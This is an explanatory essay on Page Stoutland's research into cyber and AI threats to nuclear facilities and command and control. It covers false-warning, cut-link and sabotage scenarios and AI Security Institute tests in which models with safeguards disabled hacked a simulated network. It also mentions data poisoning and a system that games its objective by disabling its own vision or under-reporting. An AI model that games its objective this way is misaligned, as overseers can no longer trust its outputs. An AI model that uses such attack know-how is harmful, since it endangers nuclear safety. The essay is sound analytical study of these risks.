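# Page Stoutland on cyber and AI threats to nuclear command and control

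## How did Page Stoutland come to work on cyber threats to nuclear facilities and weapons?

Page Stoutland is a chemist who worked for nearly twenty years at US national laboratories and then moved to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that the former senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded in 2001. At NTI he ran the scientific and technical programme and wrote, usually with colleagues, about cyberattacks on civil nuclear facilities and on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) state the central claim of this work most directly in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*: cybersecurity measures are critically important, but they "cannot, by themselves, provide sufficient confidence" in nuclear weapons systems, which include the weapons and the planning, early-warning, communication and delivery systems around them. They argue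 that a government must assume that some of its digital equipment may already be compromised, and adjust its nuclear policy accordingly.

Stoutland trained as a chemist. NTI's *Page Stoutland, Ph.D* lists a bachelor's degree from St. Olaf College in Minnesota, a chemistry doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and two postdoctoral years at Stanford. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, he helped build an instrument for picosecond infrared spectroscopy, which follows chemical reactions over trillionths of a second, and used it to study biological molecules and polymer films for laser printers. The laboratory worked mainly on national security, and he told NTI in an interview that this got him interested in what a chemist could do about chemical and biological weapons. He went to Washington for a year to work on a new programme to develop defences against them, and stayed for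 four. He became director of the Energy Department's Chemical and Biological National Security Program, and then spent ten years at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where his posts included director of strategy and head of the division for radiological and nuclear countermeasures.

Stoutland joined NTI in 2010. In an interview for NTI's twentieth anniversary, he said that neither the government nor the laboratories were "particularly nimble", and that he liked how NTI worked with Russian and Chinese experts. His cyber work began after NTI's staff surveyed how new technologies might affect nuclear security and ranked cyber near the top. In the same interview he said that recent attacks had shown that "essentially nothing is secure", including nuclear weapons systems. He noted that those attacks were not nuclear ones, so he was arguing by analogy. He had to, because when he and Pitts-Kiefer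 wrote in 2018, no one had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. Stoutland later became a consultant to NTI, whose page on him is now headed "Former Consultant".

Most of Stoutland's public work on these threats is in four texts, only one of which he wrote alone. *Outpacing Cyber Threats* (December 2016), by Alexandra Van Dine, Michael Assante and Stoutland, covers civil facilities. Van Dine worked for Stoutland's programme at NTI, and Assante directed work on industrial control systems at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. The 2018 report, by Stoutland and Samantha Pitts-Kiefer of NTI, sets out four scenarios of attack on nuclear weapons systems. Stoutland alone wrote a chapter on AI and US nuclear forces for Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a volume from the Stockholm International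 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (2020), by Dumbacher and Stoutland, covers the digital technology going into new US weapons. The 2016 and 2018 reports drew on expert groups that NTI convened, but the members did not have to agree with everything in them.

### From a warning to a launch order

A computer fault in a weapons system would be worse than one in a bank mostly because of speed. In Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's account of the American system, infrared satellites detect the plumes of ballistic missiles, radars also track the missiles, and computers process the data from both. If screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) show missiles on the way, a call goes to the White House. The president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, decides whether and how to respond, and any order then goes out to the forces. The sensors,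 links, computers and procedures that carry warnings up and orders down make up nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

The president may have only minutes between a warning of attack and the last moment to act on it, an interval specialists call decision time. The United States also keeps the option to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the attack lands. It keeps this option because its land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, where an incoming strike could destroy many of them. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

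A president is free to wait. Waiting would mainly put the land-based part of the arsenal at risk, because submarines at sea are much harder to destroy than silos. But Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that the pressure to decide in those minutes would be extreme, and just as extreme if the warning were false.

Engineers use the phrase "always/never" for two requirements: nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off or be used otherwise. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) write in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that this control must be maintained continuously for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Digital faults can undermine either requirement. Malicious code in a missile's electronics could stop it from working when ordered, and a false signal that the warning system mistakes for a real attack could lead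 to a weapon being used in error. The requirements also conflict, because a lock that makes unauthorised use harder can itself fail and prevent authorised use.

### The 2016 report on nuclear facilities

NTI started with civil facilities rather than weapons. It took up cyber threats to them in 2014, held meetings in Washington and Vienna in 2015, and convened a group of twenty specialists from nine countries, with backgrounds in nuclear engineering, industrial control, safety systems and computer security. Several worked for nuclear companies, including the French utility EDF and the uranium enrichment firm URENCO. The group had no members from Russia or China. NTI commissioned technical papers from three members, and over twelve months the group settled on four priorities. NTI released the report in Vienna on December 7, 2016, at a conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),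 according to ExchangeMonitor's *New NTI Report Shines Light on Cybersecurity Needs at Nuclear Facilities* (2016).

Van Dine and her co-authors were worried about theft and sabotage. An attacker might switch off security cameras so that an intruder could reach nuclear material, or interfere with reactor controls and cause a release of radiation. They listed terrorists, states, criminals seeking a ransom and anti-nuclear activists as possible attackers. As evidence, they compiled 23 publicly disclosed cyber incidents at nuclear facilities since 1990.

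The authors label eleven of the 23 incidents as intentional, seven as accidents, and five as having an unknown cause. The first entry is a software error that released radioactive water at Canada's Bruce station in 1990. Others involve espionage, data theft, or employees misusing their access. Twelve of the incidents date from 2010 or later, which the authors present as a rising trend. They may be right, but a list of disclosed incidents will also grow when operators get better at finding malware or more willing to admit to it.

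One of the cases began in January 2003, when a consultant connected to the corporate network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and a worm called Slammer got in. Slammer wasn't aimed at the plant and infected 75,000 servers around the world within ten minutes of its release. It carried no destructive code, but it scanned random internet addresses for new machines to infect, which flooded the networks it was on. No firewall stood between the corporate network and the plant's process control system, so the worm spread there and used up the bandwidth too. For nearly five hours, operators lost the safety parameter display system, which shows them the condition of the reactor core. The reactor was already shut down at the time. The worm exploited a known flaw in Microsoft's software, and neither network had the patch, which had been available for six months.

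The second case is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly developed to attack Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. One version closed the valves that fed gas into the centrifuges. A later one, from 2009, changed the centrifuges' speed. The two versions destroyed nearly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges. Natanz had no connection to the internet, and the later version probably came in on a USB stick.

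These cases support different conclusions. The Davis-Besse incident is a case for doing ordinary security properly, because a patch and a firewall would very likely have kept Slammer out of the plant's control system. The plant installed a firewall afterwards. Stuxnet is the only incident on the list in which a well-resourced attacker got into an isolated network and destroyed equipment.

### Why firewalls and antivirus software were not enough

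Van Dine and colleagues accepted that the usual defences, such as firewalls, antivirus programs and air gaps (the physical isolation of important computers from outside networks), had generally worked against malware that spreads at random. But they argued that a determined attacker studies one target and looks for a way around its defences, perhaps through an employee who opens a malicious attachment or a supplier whose equipment arrives at the plant already infected. Air gaps also made people complacent. Security inspectors often found network connections that nobody had intended, and infections on isolated machines sometimes went unnoticed for years.

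The shorter conference paper, Van Dine, Assante and Stoutland (2016), in *Outpacing Cyber Threats*, adds that operators had tended to regard malware on an isolated system as harmless because it could not communicate with its sender. Stuxnet did not need to communicate, because it carried its instructions with it and acted on its own.

A typical facility might contain more than a thousand digital components, some of them old and with no built-in security. An attacker looks for ways to make a system do things its engineers weren't considering when they designed it, including failing in combinations that would never occur naturally and that no safety study has examined.

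The argument is convincing for targeted attacks, but the report is not quite consistent about untargeted ones. It credits the usual defences with stopping untargeted malware, then says a few pages later that these measures "fail against even untargeted viruses". The incidents fit better with the view that the defences work when operators apply them, which they often don't.

### Four priorities

The group's first priority was to institutionalise cybersecurity. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the attacks of September 11, 2001, nuclear operators made safety and physical security part of daily routine through training, written procedures and drills, and the group wanted the same for cybersecurity. It proposed, for example, that facilities grade their digital systems by importance and restrict which products they buy for the most critical ones, with vendors having to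 show that their designs are secure. The group also proposed staff training, though a case in the report shows its limits. In 2011 about 530 employees of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee received a fake email from "human resources". Although only 57 clicked on the link and only two computers became infected, the attackers still got data out.

Second, facilities should mount an active defence. The authors meant that analysts should watch the plant's own network constantly, assume that some intruders will get in, and find and remove them. They explicitly excluded hacking back. A case from Japan shows what happens without this monitoring. Hackers posing as students sent infected documents to researchers at the University of Toyama's Hydrogen Isotope Research Center and compromised one computer. Data began to leave in November 2015, but nobody noticed until June 2016, when an outside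 body told the laboratory. Active defence teams are hard to staff because there are too few intrusion analysts and people who can take malware apart. The authors suggested that facilities share experts or borrow them from governments.

The third priority was to reduce complexity, which they called "the enemy of security." Every extra function in a device gives an intruder another possible way in, and a busy network makes the intruder harder to spot. Vendors sold control equipment with Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and even undeclared radios that plants didn't need. They recommended that operators work out what each device does, remove what they don't need, and consider going back to non-digital systems for the most critical functions. An analogue circuit has no software for a hacker to alter, but going back would mean giving up the better performance and reliability that had led plants to adopt digital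 controls. Stoutland still held this view in the anniversary interview with NTI, where he said of analogue replacements, "This won't be easy, either, but we may have to go there."

The last priority, to pursue transformation, called for research. One example was formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification; NASA and some automated train systems already used them. Another was a solid-state analogue device to protect against "Aurora" attacks, which force rotating machines out of synchrony until they break. The research was also meant to produce better models of what a cyberattack could do to a plant, since existing risk models covered accidental failures and could not handle several failures deliberately caused at the same time.

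The authors thought an active defence could start fairly soon, while simplifying a plant's systems would take years. They claimed that the priorities would "dramatically reduce the risk" of damaging attacks. But they also wrote that in most cases nobody can quantify that risk, so the claim has to rest on the reasonable judgment of the experts involved.

### The industry's answer

The nuclear industry believed it had defences against cyberattack. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's policy organisation, headed a July 2016 brief on the subject "Cyber Security Strictly Regulated by NRC" (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission). The commission did require plants to protect their computers and networks against cyberattack and published a detailed guide, and the institute gave operators a template for the security plan that their licences demanded. Operators elsewhere pointed to their plants'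 isolation from the internet. When malware was found in 2016 on a computer involved in moving fuel rods at the Gundremmingen plant in Bavaria, the operator said that it appeared to have posed no threat because the plant was isolated.

Van Dine and colleagues replied that guidance documents help against random malware but don't address the root causes. They added that the IAEA works by consensus, which is slow, and that regulators hesitate to impose costs. They also asked how an isolated plant like Gundremmingen had become infected and why nobody had noticed for so long.

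None of the entries for the 23 incidents describes an attacker causing a release of radiation, so the industry had a decent case as far as outcomes go. The case was much stronger in some countries than in others. NTI's 2016 Nuclear Security Index scored 47 countries and territories on four questions, including whether the law requires nuclear facilities to have protection against cyberattack and whether it requires tests of that protection. Thirteen, including the United States, met all four conditions, while twenty, including China, Belgium and Spain, met none. Nuclear Engineering International's *Evolving threats*, a trade-press summary of the report, repeated NTI's caution that the scores reflect laws on paper and not what plants do. An American operator could therefore fairly object to the report's general tone, but the objection did not apply in much of the rest of the world.

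### What NTI says now

All of this describes the position in 2016, and NTI's attention has since moved. Douglas Shaw, Isabelle Williams and three co-authors wrote its November 2025 report, which is mainly about nuclear forces and contains little about power plants. They thank Stoutland for expert input, but he is not a co-author and the conclusions are not his. They interviewed 32 specialists and reported the range of answers without seeking a consensus. At least six of those specialists, including James Acton and Herbert Lin, had also been members of the study group behind the 2018 report, so any agreement between the two reports is not fully independent.

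The 2016 report was about keeping intruders out of a plant's machines, but Shaw and colleagues are at least as worried about the people. Phones, apps and data brokers now reveal so much about missile crews and other staff that an adversary could use AI to identify them and deceive, harass or blackmail them in large numbers. "You don't have to touch a system to attack it," one interviewee said. An adversary could also target the president with deepfakes, poisoned data or a polished briefing written by a language model, any of which could lead the president to reason soundly from false information. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider the usual safeguard, a "human in the loop" of every decision to use nuclear weapons, necessary but not enough.

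The report also covers more physical dangers. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near five Russian air bases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. The attack showed that cheap conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces. Several interviewees also feared that AI could make it easier to enrich uranium in secret.

The paper also describes a benefit of AI, which could reduce false warnings by combining data from many more sensors. It suggests having several different models vote, so that one model's error does not trigger an alarm. Training data is an obstacle because no large nuclear attack has ever happened. Developers would have to invent the examples, and one interviewee urged great care in doing this. In discussing the spread of nuclear weapons, the paper cites an earlier study by Stoutland, Jason Arterburn and Erin Dumbacher, who applied machine learning to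 more than four million records and found 50 new leads on possible illicit nuclear trade.

Shaw and colleagues recommend that Congress set up a national commission on nuclear security innovation and that the government bring commercial technology into the nuclear complex much faster. They argue that the United States is about to spend between $1.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion replacing Cold War weapons without asking carefully enough what preventing nuclear war now requires. Their push for rapid adoption of new digital tools is in tension with the 2016 advice of Van Dine, Assante and Stoutland, who wanted fewer digital functions in critical systems and sometimes none. The two positions are compatible if the new tools stay out of the most critical controls, but the 2025 report does not specify which controls those are.

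## How could a cyberattack lead to the use of a nuclear weapon?

Two years after its report on nuclear plants, NTI published one on nuclear weapons. In it, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that hackers could cause a nuclear launch without controlling a missile. A false warning might convince a president that an attack is coming, or a broken communications link might keep the president from finding out that there is no attack. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider both scenarios more credible than a hacker sending a fake launch order. They also worry that a cyberattack could weaken deterrence without causing a launch, if a government or its enemies no longer expect its weapons to work.

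### The study group and its premise

NTI convened the study group in 2016. Its members included General Eugene Habiger, who had commanded US strategic nuclear forces, former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, and Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar of nuclear accidents. In September 2016 the group agreed the threat was real and began identifying systems an attacker might target. In June 2017 it worked through four scenarios, and members later commented on a draft. At least eleven members held or had held posts at NTI, so the group was not an outside check on NTI's views.

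The report is limited because the group looked mainly at US systems and the evidence comes from public sources. NTI wrote on its project page, *Developing Options to Address Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons*, that little is understood about these threats because the systems are so sensitive.

The premise came from *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. A task force of 24 studied the question for eighteen months, heard more than fifty briefings, and concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a "full spectrum" adversary, one that combines cyberattacks with all its other military and intelligence capabilities. Its evidence included exercises in which Pentagon "red teams" playing the enemy easily disrupted or beat US forces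 with tools available on the internet. Adversaries had also stolen large amounts of design information, and military networks contained a growing number of foreign parts.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer infer that the government can no longer guarantee that nuclear weapons systems will always operate as designed. That goes a step beyond the task force's main conclusion, which was about military computing in general. On nuclear forces, the task force called for immediate action to assess whether the deterrent could survive the worst cyberattacks and to assure the country's leaders that it could. It was also fairly hopeful, comparing the problem to the threat from German submarines in the Second World War, which the Allies contained but never eliminated.

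A second study by the board in 2017 recommended a "thin line" of important nuclear and conventional strike systems that could withstand cyberattack. According to Federal News Network, the study also advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default".

The Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018 was more reassuring. It acknowledged that adversaries were working hard on cyber weapons, but described the NC3 system as "assured and effective" for the time being. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that this could at best be a judgement about one point in time, and that the 2013 task force study was more realistic. Their reply is fair, but it also applies to that study, because the task force had finished gathering information in August 2012. The administration published no evidence that would let an outsider check its claim. The dispute is therefore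 mostly about who has the burden of proof, and it is reasonable to place it on the government because nuclear weapons must never go off by mistake.

### A false warning

The first scenario takes place at night, during a crisis with Russia. Screens at NORAD show many incoming missiles. The president's advisers know that someone may have spoofed the warning system by feeding it false signals, but they can't find out in the few minutes they have.

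The authors describe two ways to produce a false warning of an attack. An attacker could tamper with infrared sensors before the military receives them, or insert false alerts into the computers that process the sensors' data. They answer "Absolutely" to the question of whether this could happen. They think the most likely culprit is a non-state group or a third party, presumably because a state that faked its own attack would risk provoking a real one in return. A hostile state would be more likely to blind the warning system to hide a real attack.

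Their American precedent is a false alarm in June 1980. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, traces the error to a 46-cent chip. A NORAD computer regularly sent other command centres the number of missiles launched, normally 000. The chip failed and turned some of the zeros into 2s, so screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders called off the alert. The error came back three days later, while NORAD was trying to find its cause.

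Records suggest that the June 1980 false alarm came less close to disaster than Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer make it sound. They write that officials recognised the alarm as false in the minutes before the president would have had to order retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, a false alarm in November 1979 came closer, when software for simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed into NORAD's live displays. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about a minute from phoning President Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches.

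In both cases, the staff could check the warning on their screens against independent sensors. A hacker who wanted to deceive them would have to make satellites, radars and computers all show the same false attack, which is much harder than corrupting one message. But people don't always use this check promptly. In June 1980 the Pentagon's command centre raised the alert level about nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data to be false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that another fault might well cause a false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. Sagan was less sure, arguing that officers might have gone further if the fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of serious tension.

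The Soviet precedent fits the scenario better because the satellite system was wrong. On September 26, 1983, it registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as five American missiles. Much depended on the judgement of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning facility near Moscow, who received several launch warnings (UPI, 2019) and correctly treated them as false.

### Cut communications

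In the second scenario, the Russians see an unlikely warning of incoming missiles. They know hackers have been trying to get into their systems, so they try to reach their American counterparts, but the lines are down.

An attacker could cut other links. If political leaders lost contact with the military, they might have to decide without vital information or be unable to send an order. If operators lost contact with the weapons, they could not report the missiles' condition or pass on instructions. Both failures would weaken the "always" half of always/never. Losing the line between rival governments would be more dangerous in a false alarm, because that line might be the quickest way to clear up the mistake.

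The authors call these scenarios plausible and cite an incident from 2010, when a hardware failure cut communication with a squadron of 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. They write that a cyberattack "could have done the same." They may be right, but the incident shows only that such links can fail, not how an outsider would reach the equipment. It also happened in peacetime and led to nothing worse. Their other main example is a deliberate attack in 2015, when hackers who targeted Ukraine's power grid also flooded a power company's customer service lines so that customers couldn't get through about the blackout. But public phone lines are much easier to reach than military ones. Jamming is a better argument for these scenarios. It is an old technique that can interfere with the satellites nuclear forces use, and it doesn't require breaking into anything.

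### Sabotaged parts

In the third scenario, someone in a factory who has passed the company's background checks puts malicious code into a component for a nuclear weapon or a missile. The code lies dormant until the attacker activates it.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer worry less about the code working than about US officials discovering it during a crisis. The officials would then have to work out who had put it there, whether other weapons contained it and whether an attack was about to follow. The authors consider this scenario "perhaps more likely and most dangerous". They think it much less likely that the discovery would embolden an enemy to strike, or push the United States to use its weapons before it lost them.

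The evidence for the scenario is indirect. Secure foundries make many of the key weapon components, but not everything in NC3. At a 2016 workshop of the Air Force Studies Board, industry speakers confirmed that attackers can compromise the defence supply chain. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US warheads, has warned about the trend towards foreign suppliers. There are also reports that the Obama administration planned to hide cyber weapons in Russian infrastructure, and that Russian hackers had gained a foothold in American and European infrastructure. These reports show that states like to have dormant code in place, though none concerns a nuclear weapon.

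The authors argue that a credible false claim of sabotage could have the same effect as actual sabotage. Deterrence requires a government to trust its own weapons and its enemy to expect them to work. A government that hears of hidden code somewhere in a complex system can't quickly prove otherwise, especially during a crisis.

The bluffer's difficulty is making the claim credible. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that cyberattacks make poor threats, because a threat specific enough to be believed reveals what the victim needs to repair. A bluffer has no access to lose through such repairs, but has no real details to offer as proof either. The claim would work best from a state that had already shown it could get into similar systems.

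### Systems that serve two purposes

Some American satellites are dual-use, meaning they support both conventional and nuclear forces. Governments combine the two roles to save money or to have fewer systems to run, and some may do it to discourage attacks. But command and communication systems are traditional early targets in a conventional war. An enemy that disabled a dual-use satellite to hamper American ships and aircraft would also disable part of the nuclear warning or command system, and American leaders would have to guess whether the intended target was their conventional or nuclear forces.

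The risk that one side misreads an attack in this way is known as entanglement. Lindsay, then a political scientist at the University of Toronto, describes three ways it could lead to nuclear use. The victim might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. It might fear that it will soon be unable to use its own nuclear weapons. Or it might believe it is losing its chance to destroy the enemy's weapons. Any of these could happen without the attacker wanting a nuclear war or even thinking about nuclear weapons.

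Spying raises a similar problem because a spy breaking into a nuclear command network uses much the same methods as a saboteur, and can often add a destructive program later. Stuxnet, for example, began as reconnaissance. A state might break into a rival's network only to check that the rival's forces are under control, but a rival that discovered the break-in would probably assume the intruder was preparing an attack.

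### A stolen weapon

The last scenario is set in a European country where the United States keeps nuclear weapons. During political unrest, the security systems at a base fail, and the commanders temporarily lose control of the storage site. Weeks later, they find that at least one weapon is missing.

The precedent is the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey. According to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, Incirlik Air Base, which held American nuclear weapons, lost power, US aircraft could not fly, and the authorities detained the base's Turkish commander on suspicion of involvement. They write that the weapons were at serious risk. The trouble at Incirlik had military and political causes, and hackers played no part in it. It shows that a base can become chaotic, which would help a thief. The evidence for the cyber part of the scenario is a general statement that hackers have defeated access controls elsewhere.

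The authors conclude only that this scenario "should be of concern", and they don't explain how the thieves would detonate a stolen weapon. A fake launch order sent through a compromised command system would not require stealing a weapon. The authors consider this the least credible possibility now, but they think it may become more likely.

### How hard such attacks would be

None of the scenarios is given a probability. Because no cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems has been disclosed, the nuclear precedents are faults and political events. The faults show what happens after a false signal appears on a screen, but they are weak evidence of whether an attacker could put it there. Chip failures are random, whereas an attacker could wait for a crisis, when officers would be more likely to believe a warning.

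Lindsay offers some closer precedents. In Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme, the United States combined electronic warfare with other methods to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Press reports in 2017 suggested that the United States had interfered with data inside North Korea's missile systems. The 2018 report includes delivery systems in its definition of nuclear weapons systems, so if the press reports were right, an attack of the kind it describes may already have happened.

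Lindsay nevertheless thinks these operations are extremely difficult. An attacker would need detailed intelligence about secret and specialised equipment, a way to get into it, and rehearsals to give commanders confidence that the attack would work. It would also need to predict how people on the other side would respond when their systems began to fail. Stuxnet took years of preparation, and its target was a uranium enrichment plant, which should be easier to attack than the command system of a working arsenal. Lindsay expects that only a few states could do it. The most likely to try are other nuclear powers, which have their own forces to fall back on if the operation fails or the victim discovers it.

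Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a non-state group or third party is the most plausible source of a fake attack, but Lindsay believes non-state groups are unlikely to have much capability. This weakens the case for the false-warning scenario, because the actors with the best motive to trick two nuclear powers into war may be the least able to do it. The main exception is a third state with a good intelligence service, but it would need a reason to want a nuclear war between others.

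Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could make nuclear escalation more likely, and rates only four as plausible. Most depend on confusion or error, but the one he considers most dangerous does not, and it differs from anything in the four scenarios. Suppose one state secretly disables a rival's nuclear command system. It now expects to win a confrontation, so it demands more, but it can't tell the rival why because the rival would repair the damage. The rival still believes its weapons work and refuses to give way. Each side is acting sensibly on what it knows, but no settlement remains that both prefer to fighting. The danger here comes from the rival's misplaced confidence in its systems, while Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer worry mostly about governments that have lost confidence in theirs.

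Lindsay notes that a government that learns of the damage might even back down, since it has discovered that its position is weaker than it thought. He adds that warning systems have produced hundreds if not thousands of false alarms without anyone deciding to launch, though he doesn't know whether this is due to luck or good organisation. Overall, he thinks all 21 pathways are very unlikely, but that even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war matters.

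### Attackers with AI

Lindsay was writing in 2019, and AI has since made some kinds of hacking much easier. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports results from the institute's hardest simulated company network. As recently as April 2026, the institute had reported the first model to complete an easier test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. That model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in three of ten attempts.

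Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that they spent five months on it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in computing costs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

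The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

A simulated company network also differs from NC3. Being good at finding flaws doesn't give an AI model a connection to an isolated military system, secret knowledge of its equipment, or a way to make several independent sensors show the same false attack. These are most of the obstacles Lindsay described. But AI has made the skilled work of moving through an ordinary network easier once an attacker is inside, so non-state hackers now look more capable against ordinary targets than he judged them to be. The more immediate danger to nuclear forces is probably through the ordinary networks around them, such as those of parts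 suppliers and the electricity grid, both of which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer identified as weak points in 2018.

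## What changes when digital systems and machine learning are built into nuclear forces?

The United States is also building AI into its own nuclear systems. Much of its nuclear equipment dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and the replacements are mostly digital. Stoutland expected some of them to use machine learning, software that derives its rules from data rather than from a programmer. He thought machine learning could bring benefits, including fewer false alarms, but doubted that anyone understood it well enough to rely on it.

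### Stoutland's 2019 chapter

In his chapter for Boulanin's volume, Stoutland distinguishes machine learning from older automation, which follows if-then rules and which nuclear forces have used for decades. The best-known example is the Soviet system Perimetr, often called Dead Hand, which Petr Topychkanov describes in the next chapter. If its sensors confirm a nuclear attack, Perimetr sends the General Staff a yes-or-no query. If it gets no answer, it tries the "nuclear briefcase" and then the command centres of the missile forces, and it starts a retaliation only if nobody responds. Perimetr's designers could write down every step, whereas the designers of a machine learning system may not be able to say what its rules are.

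Stoutland's first example of how US forces might use machine learning was radar. Early-warning radars have to tell missiles from aeroplanes and birds, and machine learning might help them do this better, which could "in principle" mean fewer false alarms. The study he cited compared algorithms for identifying birds on radar, so the evidence for missile warning was weak. He also expected machine learning to be used in guidance, because nuclear cruise missiles fly close to the ground and have to avoid mountains and tall buildings. The other main use was detecting malware, which machine learning already did in civilian networks. He thought it reasonable to expect the same in NC3, though the technical details are secret.

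He thought these gains "may prove irresistible to developers and government sponsors", which worried him because the technology was fragile. Researchers had shown that slight changes to a stop sign could cause an algorithm to misidentify it. An attacker could sometimes cause such errors without access to the software. According to another chapter in the volume, an opponent could also "poison" the data used to train a warning system.

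Machine learning is also opaque. Stoutland asked whether officials would be comfortable acting on a system, even one that made warnings more accurate, when nobody could simply describe how it reached its answer. He also mentioned the risk of a cleaning robot switching off its own vision so that it sees no dirt. A warning system trained only to avoid false alarms could similarly score well by reporting very little.

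Stoutland compares the adoption of machine learning to the growth of computer networks. Early network developers did not foresee the security problems, and critical systems came to depend on networks that nobody could secure. He wanted machine learning analyzed before the military put it into service. The comparison is a good argument for early analysis, but the weaknesses of machine learning were already well documented by 2019. The danger was less that developers would fail to foresee problems than that they would go ahead despite knowing about them.

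Stoutland saw "a bit of good news" in that Americans seemed to agree that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He was less sure that this agreement would last if warfare got faster, or that other countries shared it. A country that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike might see an advantage in more automation. The agreement also covers only the final decision. Machine-learning software could still spread through radars, missiles and networks, including those the president relies on to know whether an attack is under way.

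### What the budget documents showed

In 2020 Dumbacher and Stoutland studied how widely the US was building digital systems and machine learning into its nuclear forces. They identified 46 programmes in the budget requests for fiscal years 2020 and 2021 that were part of nuclear modernisation or related to it, and drew on 17 interviews with specialists. They found that 41 of the programmes (89%) were getting new or upgraded digital components, and 11 (24%) were getting automation or machine learning. The Navy had the highest share of programmes getting automation or machine learning, with five of eight, followed by the Space Force with two of six, the Air Force with four of 25 and the Energy Department with none of seven.

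The 24% combines machine learning with much simpler automation. The survey relied only on public documents, and its sample leaves out many of the more than 150 US NC3 systems. Information on the Energy Department's programmes was particularly limited, which may help explain the zero. The Navy's lead comes from a handful of programmes. The survey is good evidence that digital technology was going into nearly everything, but it doesn't show how much any weapon depends on machine learning.

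It also showed that little time was left to change the designs. Of 38 Pentagon programmes still in research and development, 19 had reached operational system development, the last of the seven phases.

Digital parts can cause trouble even when no one attacks them. An electrical part in the B61-12 bomb worked in every system test, but officials were not confident that it would still work in 20 or 30 years. The problem delayed the bomb by almost two years and raised its cost by as much as $700 million. Dumbacher and Stoutland blame the use of off-the-shelf commercial parts, which do not go through the strict review that the national laboratories give their own electronics.

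Cybersecurity had not kept up with weapons purchases. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that tests had found serious vulnerabilities in weapons that programme officials believed were secure. At least four of the 46 nuclear programmes described no cybersecurity measures of their own and relied on the department's general ones. Dumbacher and Stoutland also cite a RAND report on the Air Force's nuclear modernisation, which raised the possibility that managers did not ask for more money or staff because they feared being "laughed out of the room".

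The paper's risk chart compares the sophistication of each new tool with the harm it might do. An automatic power switch for Minuteman III missiles is at the low end. The existing equipment sometimes switches between main and backup power unnecessarily, which wears out the parts. The new switch has one simple job, and its failure would not affect the launch controls. Cyber defence and early warning are at the high end because they use more advanced machine learning for more important work.

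Nuclear planning is harder to place on the chart. US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, uses a semi-automated computer system to prepare attack plans and compare their effects. The report quotes a description of this system as "right in the decision-making process", although people apparently remained involved and the government never awarded the contracts to automate possible courses of action. The whole chart reflects the authors' judgement. They call it an illustration and acknowledge that the risks are hard to quantify.

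### Early warning and FORGE

The report's main example of a high-risk use is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the ground system that processes data from existing missile-warning satellites and a new generation called Next-Gen OPIR. A manager at Raytheon, then one of the developers, compared FORGE to a smartphone because other organisations could write applications for it, each handling a particular type of data. FORGE was to use machine learning to process more data faster and to replace analysis that people still did partly by hand.

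Its supporters argued that this would give the president more time to decide. It might, but only if people trust the result. If staff have to spend the extra minutes working out why the software raised an alarm, the president has no more time to decide than before. Dumbacher and Stoutland warn that a false alarm that nobody can explain "could be catastrophic". An open system with many data sources is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 advice of Van Dine, Assante and Stoutland to keep critical systems simple.

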